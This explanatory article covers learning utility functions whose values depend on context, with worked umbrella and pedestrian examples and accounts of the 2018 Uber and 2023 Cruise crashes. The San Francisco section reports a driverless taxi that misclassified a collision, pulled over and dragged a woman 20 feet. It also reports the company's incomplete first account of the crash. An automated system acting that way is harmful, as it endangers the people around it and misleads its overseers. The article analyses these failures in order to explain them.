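# Learning a utility function when the value of an outcome depends on the situation

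## Outcomes, situations and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome of a decision, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and engineers use utility functions to describe the goals of a person, animal or machine and to work out which decision would best serve those goals. Usually nobody can write the numbers down in advance, so researchers try to learn them from people's choices, reports or ratings.

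A utility function is harder to learn when the value of an outcome depends on the situation. Having an umbrella is useful in the rain but a nuisance in sunshine, so a single utility for "has an umbrella" cannot be right in both situations.

### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses a walker who has to decide whether to take her umbrella. An outcome is what results from a decision, as far as the record or model describes it, and here there are three: she stays dry but has an umbrella to carry, she stays dry with her hands free, or she gets wet. The weather is not up to her. Facts of that kind, which hold whatever she decides, make up the context. Suppose that the chance of rain is 60% and that her utilities are these:

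| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, carrying umbrella: 5 | dry, carrying umbrella: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 |

Each decision amounts to a lottery, meaning a set of outcomes with a probability for each. To find its expected utility, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Leaving the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it comes to 5, whatever the weather. In symbols, with D for the decision and O for an outcome:

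EU(D) = Σ P(O | D) × U(O)

Here P(O | D) is the probability of outcome O if she decides on D, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. According to the theory, she should make the decision with the highest expected utility, which is to take the umbrella.

The gaps between the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three utilities were 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 5 and 10, the outcomes would be in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it 4, so she should leave it at home. The zero point and the unit do not matter, because multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves every comparison between decisions unchanged. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly measure the same temperatures with different zero points and units.

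### Learning the numbers from choices

Suppose an observer cannot see the table but records the forecast each morning and whether the walker takes her umbrella. If her utilities are 0, 5 and 10, she leaves it at home whenever the chance of rain is below one half. If they are 2, 4 and 8, she leaves it at home whenever the chance is below two thirds. The forecast at which she switches therefore shows where "dry, carrying umbrella" lies between the worst outcome and the best, which is halfway up in the first case and a third of the way up in the second. If the observer sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, her switching point determines the utility of "dry, carrying umbrella". That utility is then identified, meaning that no other value would fit the same observations equally well.

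John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences among lotteries meet four consistency conditions, she always maximises the expected value of some utility function. Her preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit.

Real walkers are less consistent, and the same woman may take her umbrella on Monday but leave it on Tuesday under the same forecast. A learner therefore also needs a choice rule, which is an assumed link between expected utility and how often people choose a decision. *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) describes a program that learns utilities from records of decisions by assuming that the probability of a decision is proportional to its expected utility. If taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, the walker would take it on average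 five mornings out of nine. The learner uses the rule to infer utilities from the observed frequencies, so a different rule would give different utilities for the same records.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Savage wanted to infer preferences from choices and distrusted answers to introspective questions. Loosely, a person prefers one act to another if she would choose it when those two were the only acts available. As a compromise, he allowed asking people what they would do in a given situation. He also recognized that a choice can mislead, because someone who picks one of two things may not care which she gets. To test for this, he proposed adding a tiny bonus to either option and seeing whether her choice follows the bonus. He admitted that this begs the question to some extent, since the tester must already know what a small bonus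 is to her.

### What "it depends on the situation" can mean

Suppose the observer's diary now records the weather and whether the walker has an umbrella with her, but not whether she gets wet. The only outcomes are then "umbrella" and "no umbrella". In the rain, her utility is 5 with the umbrella and 0 without it. In sunshine, it is 5 with the umbrella and 10 without it. A context-free utility function, written U(O), gives each outcome a single number, so it cannot rank "umbrella" above "no umbrella" in the rain and below it in sunshine.

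A context-relative utility function, written U(O;X), assigns a number to each combination of outcome and context, so it can represent all four values. The notation comes from Hammond and Belle, whose program learns whichever kind of function the user specifies. Economists use the term "state-dependent utility", usually for cases where a person chooses before she knows the context.

That leaves open why the number varies. Someone who says that the value of an umbrella depends on the weather could mean any of three things.

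She may mean that the context changes how likely an outcome is. If the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain, the walker should take her umbrella. If it gives a 20% chance, she should leave it, because leaving it has an expected utility of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, against 5 for taking it. She behaves differently on the two mornings although she dislikes getting wet equally on both. A context-free utility function is enough here because the context affects only the probabilities. An observer without the forecasts could easily mistake the change in her behavior for a change in her preferences.

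The context can also change how good an outcome is. Getting soaked hardly matters on a hot afternoon but is miserable in January. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example that Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738. A lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Buying it may be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. Both men face the same prizes and probabilities, so the difference must lie in what the prizes are worth to each of them.

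The remaining possibility is that the description of the outcome is too coarse, as it is in the poorer diary. The walker cares about being dry and having her hands free. Once the observer records those things, the utility function needs three numbers instead of four and no longer depends on the weather. Savage has a similar case. A person going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. She prefers the suit, but would switch if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage explained this apparent change in the suit's value by taking the relevant consequences to be things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach fiddling with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than owning the suit. He assumed that preferences among those consequences stay the same wherever the picnic is.

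A choice that changes with the weather fits all three readings. Forecasts would help the observer tell a change in probability from a change in worth, and a fuller record of what happened to the walker would help the observer spot a coarse description. Even with both, the observer could treat a change in worth as a difference in description, by recording "wet in January" and "wet in July" as two outcomes rather than one outcome in two contexts. Including a fact about the context in the outcome is called redescription.

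### What the chooser knows, and what is on offer

A walker who looks out of the window and sees rain knows her context. She compares the two outcomes as they are in rain, and their worth in sunshine has no bearing on her choice. If she leaves at eight for a walk at noon, she does not know the context yet and has to weigh both:

EU(D) = Σ P(X) × [ Σ P(O | D, X) × U(O;X) ]

The inner sum is the expected utility of the decision in one context, and the outer sum averages these expected utilities over contexts, weighted by their probabilities.

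These cases pose different problems for the observer. If the walker can see the weather and the observer has recorded it, he can split his diary into rainy and sunny days and learn from each set separately. However, the utilities he learns from the two sets have no common scale, because she never chooses between rain and sunshine. If she does not know the weather, her decision does weigh outcomes in rain against outcomes in sunshine, but it combines how much she would mind each outcome with how likely she thinks rain is. The walker may also have known the weather when the observer did not, in which case the context is missing from his data.

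So far the context has been a fact about the world, but it can also be the set of options on offer. In Savage's example, a man who feels hot would like a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. If he chooses among all three, he takes the swim, and the experimenter doesn't learn whether he prefers the shower or the beer. If she then offers him those two, he is choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man could instead rank all three, and the experimenter could draw two at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank them honestly.

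As Savage noted, the device works only if the man's preferences stay the same whichever pair comes up. If the beer's value to him depends on what else he could have had, the menu is part of the context, and a record that leaves out the options he rejected is incomplete.

The value of an outcome can also depend on the decision itself, a possibility that *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) discusses at length. For example, a manager can make high profits more likely by working harder, but the same profit may be worth less to her after a gruelling year. Her effort is not part of the context in the sense used here, because she chooses it.

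### Savage's assumption

In the umbrella example, the probabilities came from the forecast. Savage tried to do something harder and recover both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences among acts alone. He called the possible contexts "states of the world" and the outcomes "consequences", and he treated an act as a list that attaches one consequence to each state. The usual reading of his theory assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state. For example, being dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5 in both rain and sunshine. A textbook chapter, *State independence*, calls such outcomes constant and treats them as a key element in getting unique probabilities and utilities.

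An example with two walkers shows why the theory needs it. The first has the utilities in the table and thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. The second thinks it is 0.2, but her utilities are three times those in the table in rain and half those in the table in sunshine. For her, taking the umbrella is worth 15 in rain and 2.5 in sunshine, while leaving it is worth 0 and 5. Her expected utility is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5 for taking it and 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4 for leaving it, the same as the first walker's. Their expected utilities would also match for every other bet about the weather, since 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so no choice between acts could tell the two walkers apart.

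Baccelli gives the proof for any number of states. Replacing the probability p of a state with another positive probability q, and multiplying every utility in that state by p/q, leaves the product of probability and utility unchanged. Savage's assumption leaves only the probability of 0.6, because it rules out the second walker, who values the same outcome at 15 in one state and 2.5 in another.

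Part of the assumption can be tested. One of Savage's postulates is that learning which state obtains never reverses a preference between two consequences. Another is that the event a person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. An experiment could show that someone violates either postulate. But both walkers satisfy both postulates, so their choices cannot show whether the stronger claim is true, that a consequence is worth the same *amount* in every state. Baccelli concludes that Savage's theorem does not give probabilities a satisfactory foundation in behaviour. This matters in practice when, for instance, the unknown state is a person's health and the consequence is money.

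Savage's approach also requires acts that yield the same consequence in every state, because he defined a preference between two consequences as a preference between two such acts. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, object that many of these acts are impossible. They use Savage's own example, in which a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. One possible consequence is a six-egg omelet, so the theory requires an act that produces a six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is bad. The picnic example has the same problem, because a refreshing swim would have to be available where there is no water. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) says that supposing the same consequences in every state "makes no sense" where someone may die or suffer serious injury.

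Gaifman and Liu propose a repair. They show that two constant acts are enough for problems with finitely many events, acts and consequences, and they let the utility of any other consequence depend on the states in which it occurs. The six-egg omelet then needs a value only in states where the sixth egg is good. Everything else is still measured against the two constant acts, so anyone who doubts that their consequences are worth the same in every state also has reason to doubt the probabilities.

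## The evasive manoeuvre and the pedestrian

A driver comes up to a pedestrian who is standing at the kerb. She either steps into the road or stays where she is, and the driver either evades, by swerving or braking hard, or keeps course. Suppose that an engineer has a file of many such encounters and wants to learn from it how good each manoeuvre is. Every entry shows whether the pedestrian stepped out and which manoeuvre the driver chose, but not what happened next. The example is imaginary, and so are the drivers' utilities:

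| | Evade | Keep course |
|---|---|---|
| She steps out | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| She stays | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The context is whether the pedestrian steps out. The manoeuvre has to serve as the outcome because the file contains nothing that came after it. Hammond and Belle (2021), in *Learning tractable probabilistic models for moral responsibility*, allow this because data on outcomes may be missing and it sometimes makes sense to treat a decision as an end in itself.

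We assume that the drivers choose each manoeuvre with a probability proportional to its utility. The two utilities in each row add up to 1, so they equal the probabilities of the two choices. Drivers evade 90% of the time when the pedestrian steps out and 20% of the time when she stays. The engineer sees these percentages but not the table of utilities.

### One number for each manoeuvre

If the engineer fits a context-free function U(O), he gets one number for evading and one for keeping course. No pair can match both 90% and 20%, so the fit has to be a compromise that depends on how much weight each situation gets.

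Giving the two situations equal weight puts evading at (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55 and keeping course at 0.45. According to this function, evading is the better manoeuvre.

Most pedestrians stay on the kerb, though, and the engineer may prefer to count every encounter once. Suppose the file has 1,000 encounters and the pedestrian steps out in 50. Drivers evade in 45 of those 50 and in 190 of the other 950, for a total of 235 evasions. The fitted utilities are now 0.235 for evading and 0.765 for keeping course, so keeping course is much better.

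In general, if pedestrians step out in a fraction q of the encounters, the fitted utility of evading is

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q

This passes one half at q = 3/7, or about 43%. The function ranks keeping course higher when q is below that value and evading higher when q is above it. The drivers' utilities stay the same throughout. The only difference is how often pedestrians stepped out during data collection, so the fitted ranking reflects the mix of situations in the data.

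A car that maximised the second function would keep course every time, including the 50 times when somebody is in the road. An average would hardly show the problem, because the car would still choose the better manoeuvre in 95% of encounters. On the drivers' own utilities it would score 0.765 per encounter, against 0.805 for a car that evaded exactly when the pedestrian stepped out. More data would not help, since a million encounters with the same mix would give 0.235 again, only more precisely.

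The mix of situations in a real data set may be very different from the mix in ordinary traffic. In *Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation*, Roth, Stapel and colleagues (2022) staged 93 encounters on two empty public roads, with four trained drivers and four pedestrians. Every pedestrian was on her way to cross in front of the car, and whether she stopped at the kerb depended on which of nine scripted scenarios was being run. They ran each scenario between 8 and 20 times, because they wanted to predict people's paths and needed enough examples of rare and dangerous combinations. A U(O) fitted to these encounters would therefore partly reflect the mix of scenarios they chose to stage.

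The stretch of road in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 is at the other extreme. At the request of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the city counted 66 people on foot there in a day, and a musical event nearby probably raised that number. The northbound lanes alone carried about 16,800 vehicles a day. A data file from that road would contain almost nothing about pedestrians stepping into traffic.

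### One number for each manoeuvre in each situation

The obvious remedy is to fit U(O;X). The engineer splits the file in two, fits each part and recovers the four numbers in the table. A car that uses these numbers and can see the pedestrian will evade when she steps out and keep course when she stays where she is.

However, he recovered the table partly by luck, because other sets of four numbers would fit the file just as well. Which sets fit depends on the choice rule.

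Under proportional choice, the probability of evading in context X is

P(evade | X) = U(evade;X) / [U(evade;X) + U(keep;X)]

Multiplying both utilities by the same positive factor doesn't change the choice probabilities, because the factor cancels. Utilities of 18 and 2 produce 90% evasions, just as 0.9 and 0.1 do. Adding a constant does change them. Adding 1 to both 0.9 and 0.1, for example, lowers the probability of evading to 1.9 / 3, or 63%. The choices therefore identify the ratio of the two utilities, which is 9 to 1 if she steps out and 1 to 4 if she stays. They don't determine the size of the utilities, so the engineer can pick a different factor for each situation. The rule also gives zero a special meaning, since nobody ever chooses a manoeuvre with a utility of zero, and it doesn't allow negative utilities.

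Many researchers instead assume that the probability of a decision is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, a rule often called Boltzmann rationality:

P(evade | X) = exp U(evade;X) / [exp U(evade;X) + exp U(keep;X)]

Adding a constant c to both utilities multiplies every exponential by exp c, which cancels, so the engineer can't determine the constant, but he can calculate the difference between the utilities from the odds. Evading is better by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 if the pedestrian steps out and worse by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 if she stays. These utilities differ from the earlier ones, although the file is the same. Hammond and Belle mention a variant in which the probability is proportional to the exponential minus 1. This gives a worthless decision zero probability, but neither the factor nor the constant then cancels exactly.

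The exponential rule settles the unit of measurement, which proportional choice leaves open, only by assumption. The rule usually multiplies the utilities by a number, β, that represents how reliably people pick the better option. The data in the file determine only the product of β and the difference in utility. By setting β to 1 in both situations, the engineer has assumed that drivers choose as reliably in the half second after someone steps out as they do when passing someone who is standing still. If they choose less reliably in the emergency, 2.20 is too low.

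Under the remaining rule, perfect maximising, a driver always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Her manoeuvres then show only which of the two outcomes is better in each situation. To learn more, the engineer would have to observe choices among lotteries. As with the umbrella, these choices do not determine the unit or the zero point, because replacing every utility U in one situation by aU + b, where a is positive, turns each lottery's expected utility EU into a × EU + b, which preserves the ranking. He can pick a different a and b for each situation. With only two outcomes, he can learn only their order, because some a and b will turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. Lotteries add information only if there is a third outcome whose utility lies between the other two.

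| Choice rule | What the choices leave open in each context | What they identify there |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | a positive factor | ratios of utilities |
| Exponential, with β known | an added constant | differences between utilities |
| Perfect maximising over lotteries | a positive factor and an added constant | ratios of differences |

Hammond and Belle rescale the learned utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and note that changing the unit or zero point does no harm to their calculations. That holds when the same change applies to the whole function. An engineer who rescaled each situation separately, so that its best manoeuvre scored 1 and its worst 0, would be assuming that the stakes are the same whether or not somebody is in the road.

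### When the car has to commit beforehand

An open factor is harmless as long as the car can see which situation it is in. Suppose the engineer multiplies the utilities for the situation where the pedestrian steps out by 20, giving 18 for evading and 2 for keeping course. The drivers' choices stay the same, and so does what the car should do in each situation.

Now put a parked van in front of the pedestrian, so that the car has to commit to a manoeuvre before it can tell whether she will step out. The probability that she does is 5%. With the original utilities, evading has an expected utility of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235, and keeping course has 0.765. These are the numbers that the context-free fit produced, so U(O) does have one use: it suits a car that cannot see the context and drives in the same mix of situations, provided that the two rows of the table share a unit. With the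 factor of 20 the result is different:

- evade: 0.05 × 18 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 1.09
- keep course: 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.86

The car should now evade. The decision changes once the factor exceeds 14.25, and the file contains no data on whether it does. Most people would say the factor should be large, since a life is at stake if the pedestrian steps out and only some comfort if she doesn't. That is a sensible judgement, but the engineer has to supply it. We couldn't tell the two walkers in the umbrella example apart because a difference in their probabilities could offset a difference in their utilities. Here we know the probability, but we still lack a common unit for utility in the two situations, because none of the drivers ever had to weigh one situation against the other.

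With the original utilities, the car should evade if the probability of her stepping out exceeds 3/7 (about 43%), and the factor of 20 lowers this threshold to 3.6%.

Under the exponential rule with β equal to 1, evading is worse by 0.95 × 1.39 − 0.05 × 2.20 = 1.21, so the car should keep course. The unknown constants do not affect this result, since each one changes the utility of both manoeuvres in its situation by the same amount. They would matter for choosing a route. If both stepping-out utilities dropped by 100, no driver's manoeuvre would change, but a long detour around the school gates might become worthwhile. The unknown reliability can change which manoeuvre is better, because the car should evade if β is less than about a twelfth as large when the pedestrian steps out as when she stays.

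Real cars are often in this position even without a parked van. As Roth and colleagues note, a pedestrian can stop or change direction in an instant, so a car that waits until she is in its path may react too late. When they wrote, the safety systems on the market relied mostly on where a pedestrian was and much less on where she might go next. Manufacturers had designed them conservatively, with a high threshold in the terms used here, to avoid unnecessary automatic braking and evasive steering.

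Their own model tries to improve the probability. It uses the angle of the pedestrian's head to estimate whether she has seen the car, and combines this with her distance from the kerb and whether the two are on a collision course. It also uses the driver's head or eyes to estimate whether the driver has seen her. A pedestrian who has seen the car will probably stop, and a driver who has seen an inattentive pedestrian will probably brake. They tested predictions 1.5 seconds ahead, in which time a car at their target speed of 20 km/h travels about eight metres. Models with these cues mostly predicted better than those without them when the pedestrian or the car changed its motion, and did about as well otherwise. In one scenario the pedestrian looked at the car and crossed anyway. The cues made predictions of her path worse in that scenario, because the model had learned to predict that an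 aware pedestrian would stop.

Using this kind of prediction, a car might estimate the chance at 2% for a pedestrian who has seen it and 30% for one who is looking the other way. A 30% chance doesn't justify swerving with the original utilities, but it is more than enough with the factor of 20.

The engineer could learn the factor k from drivers who had to act while uncertain. If they start to evade at a 2% chance of the pedestrian stepping out, then 0.02 × 0.8k = 0.98 × 0.6, so k is about 37. But he would need to know what chance the drivers had in mind. A nervous driver who thinks the chance is 20% will evade at the same moment as a calmer one who thinks it is 2% and cares more about the pedestrian.

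### Recording what happens to the pedestrian

So far the outcomes have been the manoeuvres themselves. A swerve has no value in itself, so a better file would include what happened to the people involved. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: the car hits the pedestrian ("struck", utility 0), the passengers are shaken ("jolted", utility 0.8), or nothing happens (utility 1). If the pedestrian steps out, keeping course strikes her with probability 0.9, and otherwise nothing happens. Evading always misses her and jolts the passengers.

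| | Evade | Keep course |
|---|---|---|
| She steps out | jolted: 0.8 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| She stays | jolted: 0.8 | nothing happens: 1 |

Evading is again better if the pedestrian steps out and worse if she stays, but each outcome now has only one utility. The context affects only how likely each outcome is, so U(O) is enough. Philosophers disagree about how far one may redescribe outcomes in this way.

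With these numbers, the better manoeuvre still has the higher expected utility in each situation, but the predicted choice rates don't match the file. Under proportional choice, drivers with these utilities would evade 44% of the time when the pedestrian stayed on the kerb, whereas the drivers in the file did so 20% of the time. To match the file, the engineer could lower "jolted" to 0.25 and raise the chance of striking her to about 97%, but only if he doesn't already know that chance. Redescription moves part of the problem from the utilities to the probabilities, so a mistake about how often cars hit people who step out will cause a mistake about how much drivers dislike being jolted.

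In exchange he gets a common unit. "Jolted" has the same utility in both situations, so encounters with a pedestrian on the kerb and encounters with one in the road both help estimate the same three numbers. He can then work out that a car should keep course if it has to commit at 5%, because keeping course has an expected utility of 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.955, against 0.8 for evading.

That answer is callous because this scale puts striking a pedestrian only five times as far below "nothing happens" as a jolt. Keeping course strikes her with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the car should evade if striking her is more than about 22 times as bad as a jolt. Any humane driver would consider it far worse than that. But if the drivers are perfect maximisers who always evade when somebody is in the road, we can infer from their choices only that 0.9 times the harm of striking her exceeds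 the harm of a jolt, which makes striking her at least 1.1 times as bad. We can learn very little from easy decisions about how much worse one outcome is than another, even when the outcomes are well described.

Lin, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021), in *A Utility Maximization Model of Pedestrian and Driver Interactions*, use a function of this kind for simulated road users. Each road user gains utility from progress towards its goal and loses utility for speed, acceleration and any predicted collision. For a car, the collision penalty is proportional to the square of the braking needed to stop in time, and is zero if no collision is predicted. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs to brake at 2.5 m/s² if the collision point is 20 metres away and at 5 m/s² if it is 10 metres away, so halving the distance quadruples the penalty. The same speed can therefore have a different utility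 in different encounters, even though the formula and its weights stay the same.

They set the weight on progress to 1, because multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the comparison between actions unchanged. A simulated pedestrian's preferred walking speed, for instance, is the weight on progress divided by twice the weight on speed, so watching her walk reveals only the ratio of the two weights. The open factor remains, but a single one covers every encounter, whereas the engineer's four-number function has a separate one for each situation.

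Even then, behaviour narrowed the weights only to a region of possible values. Lin and colleagues simulated two pedestrians on crossing paths, running each setting of the weights with 100 pairs of starting speeds. One condition for a setting to pass was that the pedestrian due to arrive first went first in more than 80% of the runs.

People on the road care about more than the outcomes "struck", "jolted" and "nothing happens". *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports interviews with 18 experts on automated vehicles, whose reasons for choosing one manoeuvre over another fell into thirteen categories. When they discussed overtaking a cyclist, they consistently put safety first and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against one another. They treated compliance with traffic rules as flexible, depending on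 the context. An engineer who wanted to model this would have to add rule-breaking to his outcomes and then decide how to represent the flexibility. He could let the utility of crossing a solid line depend on whether there was a cyclist to pass, or he could record "crossed the line to give a cyclist room" as a separate outcome.

### When one scale serves every context

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave a general condition for this in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Outcomes are utility independent of the context if a person's ranking of lotteries over those outcomes is the same in every context. If the ranking never changes, the utility functions for different contexts can differ only in their zero point and unit:

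U(O;X) = a(X) + b(X) × u(O), with b(X) always positive

A single scale u(O) can guide a car in every context it can detect if, and only if, the ranking of outcomes does not change between contexts. The manoeuvres in the engineer's file do not meet this condition, because the ranking of evading and keeping course reverses when the pedestrian steps out.

Failures can be harder to spot. In both a car full of belted passengers and a minibus with people standing in the aisle, "nothing happens" is best, with a utility of 1, "jolted" comes next, and "struck" is worst, with a utility of 0. Suppose a jolt has a utility of 0.8 in the car but only 0.5 in the minibus, where people may fall. If the pedestrian ahead might step out, and keeping course would strike her with probability 0.3, the expected utility of keeping course is 0.7. The car should therefore evade, and the minibus should keep course.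 The order of the three outcomes is the same in both vehicles, but the ranking of lotteries differs, so an engineer who checked only the order would wrongly conclude that one scale was enough. He could fix this by recording "passenger falls" as a separate outcome.

Utility independence also allows b(X) to vary between contexts. Multiplying all the utilities in one context by 20 changes no ranking within that context, so utility independence can hold even when the stakes differ greatly between contexts. The single scale is enough for a car that has to commit beforehand only if b(X) is also the same in every context.

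### Tempe, 2018

In the worked example, the car knows whether the pedestrian has stepped out, or at least how likely she is to. Two real collisions show how important this knowledge is.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving was travelling at 45 miles per hour in Tempe while a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never predicted her path correctly. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent it by braking within the limits Uber had set. The design relied on the human operator to take over in such cases, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up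 about one second before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

*Blind Spot*, a short account published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that 1.5 seconds before impact the car planned to swerve around what it had classified as a stationary object. Moments later it detected a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan, which had not allowed for the movement. Uber's developers had switched off emergency steering and braking because both were known to behave erratically. With 1.2 seconds left, another second passed before the system alerted the operator that the car was slowing down.

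The developers held the car back because a test car that swerves or brakes hard for hazards that aren't there is itself dangerous. But how long to hold it back depends on the chance that the hazard is real and on how much worse it is to hit someone than to swerve unnecessarily. The engineer's file doesn't specify the second factor. The worked example also leaves out the effect of delay. A manoeuvre that would have worked at three seconds may be useless at one.

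According to the NTSB report, the system was also designed not to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Whatever the developers had in mind, a car would behave this way if its utility function treated "struck" as a single outcome, with the same value at 39 miles per hour as at 15. Hard braking would then have drawbacks but no benefit. Here the fault is in how the outcome is described, and an engineer could correct it by including the speed of impact.

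Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). If the company's estimate is right, better recognition would have given the car time for a controlled stop, and nobody would have needed to decide how much risk justifies a swerve.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco. Cruise commissioned one report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and another from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a timeline.

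The woman was crossing against the signal when oncoming traffic stopped her in the lane next to the taxi's. A human driver hit her there, and the impact sent her into the taxi's path. The taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. It sent the command to brake half a second later, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her with a front wheel.

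The taxi then stopped, and about a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over. It had classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is reasonable after a side impact because it takes the car out of traffic, but it is terrible when a person is underneath. The taxi dragged her for 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The value of pulling over depends on the context, just as the value of evading does, and an engineer could write a context-relative utility function that gives it a high value when no one is under the car and a very low one when someone is. That would not have helped here, because the car would have used the value for the wrong case. It needed to allow for the possibility that it had misclassified the situation. If moving off with a person underneath is a thousand times as bad as blocking a lane, a car should pull over only when the chance of someone being there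 is below about one in a thousand. The taxi had correctly classified a pedestrian directly in front of it 0.3 seconds before the impact and had then lost track of her, although her legs were still in view of its cameras.

The car could also have waited. Remote staff who could see and hear what had happened connected to it within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their approval before it moved again. In Tempe, a second's delay used up most of the time that was left, whereas in San Francisco, waiting a few seconds would have blocked a lane but provided the missing fact. How long a car should wait before acting therefore also depends on the context.

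The system never recognised that anyone was there. The taxi eventually stopped because a wheel was slipping against the woman's body, which the system treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise the taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Some of the first accounts of the collision were incomplete too. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, not that it had then dragged her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise said the department gave the failure to disclose the dragging as one of its reasons. An engineer who entered the collision in his file from those first accounts would have recorded that the car hit someone and stopped, and would have had no reason to lower the utility of pulling over.

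## A program that learns utilities and assigns blame

The engineer fitted his utility function to the pedestrian file by hand. Hammond and Belle (2021), in *Learning tractable probabilistic models for moral responsibility and blame*, describe a program that fits a utility function to any record of contexts, decisions and outcomes, then uses it to calculate how much blame someone deserves for a bad outcome. They tried it on a survey about runaway trolleys, on simulated cancer patients and on a management game.

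### Degrees of blame

The definition of blame comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Suppose that someone did a when she could have done a′, and we want to know how far she is to blame for some bad outcome. The first ingredient is how much more likely she made it:

δ = P(bad outcome | a) − P(bad outcome | a′), or 0 if this is negative

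The second is cost. In one of their examples, Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, but he did nothing and Tom died. Doing nothing raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, yet few people would blame Bob, because the alternative would have cost him so much. If the cost of the alternative, c(a′), is higher than the cost of what she did, c(a), the difference therefore reduces the blame:

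blame = δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Whoever is judging chooses N, which has to be larger than any cost. When N is very large, cost hardly reduces blame. When N is just above the cost of Bob's life, his blame is close to zero. If there are several alternatives, the overall blame is the highest score among them.

Hammond and Belle illustrate this with Alfred, who is walking to work without his umbrella. He thinks there is an even chance of rain, and an even chance that going back for the umbrella will make him late. Being on time is worth 2 to him and staying dry is worth 3. Going back has an expected utility of 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and walking on has 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. Going back raises his chance of being late by 0.5, but walking on would lower his expected utility by 0.5. With N = 2, his blame for being late if he goes back is 0.5 × (2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.375.

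A person's blame is measured separately for each outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a lever that cannot save five people but would cut a sixth person's chance of dying from 1 to 0.2. Someone who doesn't pull it bears no blame for the deaths of the five, who would have died anyway, but bears some blame for the death of the sixth. The blame score also doesn't depend on intention, which they define separately, so a person who diverts a trolley to save five people can be fully to blame for the death of the one it kills instead.

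They would use whatever probabilities seem most appropriate, which are not always the person's own. A driver who has had several beers may honestly believe that an accident is unlikely, but his belief shouldn't excuse him. For a doctor who hadn't read the warnings about a drug, they could use the probabilities he would have had if he had read them.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave it partly to the modeller to decide which features of an action count as costs, and suggest effort, danger and emotional upheaval. Hammond and Belle's program takes the cost of an action to be minus its expected utility, averaged over contexts:

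c(a) = − Σ P(X) × [ Σ P(O | a, X) × U(O;X) ]

Under this definition, the cost to Bob of saving Tom is the value of Bob's life minus the value of Tom's. The definition also adds up utilities from different contexts, which causes problems later.

### How the program learns

The program starts by learning how often each combination of context, decision and outcome occurs. It stores the probabilities in a branching diagram called a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, which lets the user rule out impossible combinations in advance. In Alfred's case, whether it rains, whether he fetches the umbrella, whether he is late and whether he gets wet are yes-or-no facts that can combine in 16 ways. If he gets wet exactly when it rains and he hasn't fetched the umbrella, and can be late only if he fetches it, six combinations are left. In the trolley survey, such rules cut more than eight million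 combinations to 180.

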